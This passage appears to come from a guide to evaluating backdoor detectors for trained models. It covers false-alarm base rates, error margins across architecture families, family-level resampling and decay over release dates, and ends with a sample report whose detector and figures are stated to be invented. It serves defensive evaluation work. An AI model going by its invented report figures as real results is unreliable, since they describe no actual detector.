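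Even large tests are too small to support claims about rare backdoors. Suppose a detector with a true detection rate of 90% raised no false alarms on the roughly 240 clean test models in TrojAI's Round 6. If one in a thousand models in use had a backdoor, the share of the detector's alarms that were real could still be as low as about 7%. For at least half to be real, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%, and showing that would take about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm.

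### Many models, few families

These limits apply to more models of the kind tested, but they are a poor guide to results on a new architecture, because a detector tends to succeed or fail together on models that share an architecture. Testing 100 models in each of six architectures gives 600 observations about those six, but only six about how detection varies between architectures.

The margin of error on ArcGen's results for the colour photographs depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as an observation. ArcGen's AUCs on the three architectures missing from its training were 0.85, 0.88 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.82. The figures from Yang and colleagues imply about 256 clean and 256 backdoored test models for each architecture. The 95% margin on the mean is about 0.02 either way if the evaluator treats all these models as independent. It rises to about 0.17 if the three architectures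 are the observations, since the standard deviation between them is 0.07. The average for new architectures could then be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.

A buyer usually has one new architecture and cares more about the result on it than about the average. The 95% range for the next architecture is about 0.48 to 1, so these three results don't rule out that ArcGen would fail on it. Both ranges assume that the tested architectures are a fair sample of those the buyer might encounter.

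With more families, the evaluator can calculate the margin by resampling, which needs fewer assumptions about how the scores vary:

1. From the *k* tested families, draw *k* at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the models of each family drawn, and calculate the mean AUC over the families.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
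4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

Resampling individual models instead of families would give a range that is far too narrow, but resampling families also gives too narrow a range when there are only a few. With ArcGen's three new architectures, no resampled mean can fall below 0.75, the lowest score in the test. With six families, a third of the resamples leave out the worst family. For fewer than about ten families, it is better to list every result and use the wider margin based on the standard deviation between families.

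A comparison between two detectors can be much more precise than an estimate of either one's performance, provided both run on the same families. On the same three architectures, ArcGen's AUC was higher than MNTD's by 0.27, 0.29 and 0.23, a mean gain of 0.27 with a margin of error of about 0.08. The test gives quite good evidence that ArcGen beats MNTD on new architectures, but only an imprecise estimate of how well ArcGen does on them.

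The worst family's score needs its own margin of error, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 80% in all six families, and the evaluator tests 20 backdoored models in each. There is about a 42% chance that at least one family will score 65% or less by luck.

### Scores by release date

A developer may also want to know how quickly a detector goes out of date. To measure this, an evaluator can adapt AUT, which averages a malware classifier's score over successive months, by replacing the months with model families in order of release. The developer builds the detector using only families released before a cutoff date, and the evaluator tests it on later ones.

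Suppose the detection rates on four later families, from oldest to newest, are 0.85, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.40. The AUT is 0.69.

One weakness of the measure is that the first and last families count only half as much as the others, because each belongs to one neighbouring pair instead of two. This hardly matters over 48 months, but in this example it gives too little weight to the newest and worst result. The plain mean, which counts every family equally, is 0.675.

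Families also appear irregularly. There may be several in one year and none in the next, and the order of two families from the same month is arbitrary. Grouping families by year avoids some of these problems, but *TESSERACT* advises having enough samples in every period. A claim about architectures therefore needs several families per year, since a year with one family gives only one observation.

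Newer architectures are not always harder for a detector, so a low AUT may come from one difficult design in the middle of the period. As with malware, a report should give the AUT next to the yearly scores, but it is better left out when a test has only three or four families.

### A one-page report

The form below covers an invented detector, Gatehouse 1.0. All its figures are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
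|---|---|
| Claim | Gatehouse finds patch triggers in ten-class image classifiers with new architectures |
| New in the test | The architecture, and the team that built the models |
| Same as in development | The task, the type of trigger and the range of training recipes |
| Development models | 600 clean and 600 backdoored, from six architecture families: four for training and two for setting the threshold |
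| Test models | 240 clean and 240 backdoored, from six other families |
| Rejected models | 31, because their triggers worked less than 90% of the time |
| Threshold | 0.61, the lowest with at most 5% false positives in both threshold families; the developers froze it before the test |
| Models without a verdict | None |
| Baseline | New models from the four training families: AUC 0.97, 92% true positives, 4% false positives |
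| Not tested | Other types of trigger, attackers who know the detector, language models |

The results for each test family use the frozen threshold:

| Test family and release year | AUC | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2021) | 0.96 | 36 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| B (2021) | 0.94 | 35 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| C (2022) | 0.92 | 34 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| D (2023) | 0.93 | 33 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
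| E (2024) | 0.88 | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| F (2025), the worst | 0.71 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Mean of the six | 0.89 | 78% | 7.5% |
| 95% range for the average new family | 0.79–0.99 | 60–95% | 0.5–15% |
| 95% range for the next new family | 0.63–1 | 31–100% | 0–26% |

The pooled AUC is 0.85. The detection rate falls from 89% for models released in 2021 to 45% for those released in 2025, with an AUT of 0.77. Because Family F has only 40 backdoored and 40 clean models, its true detection rate could be from 29% to 62%, and its true false positive rate from 9% to 36%.

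The share of flagged models that have a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are:

| Prevalence | All six families | Family F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
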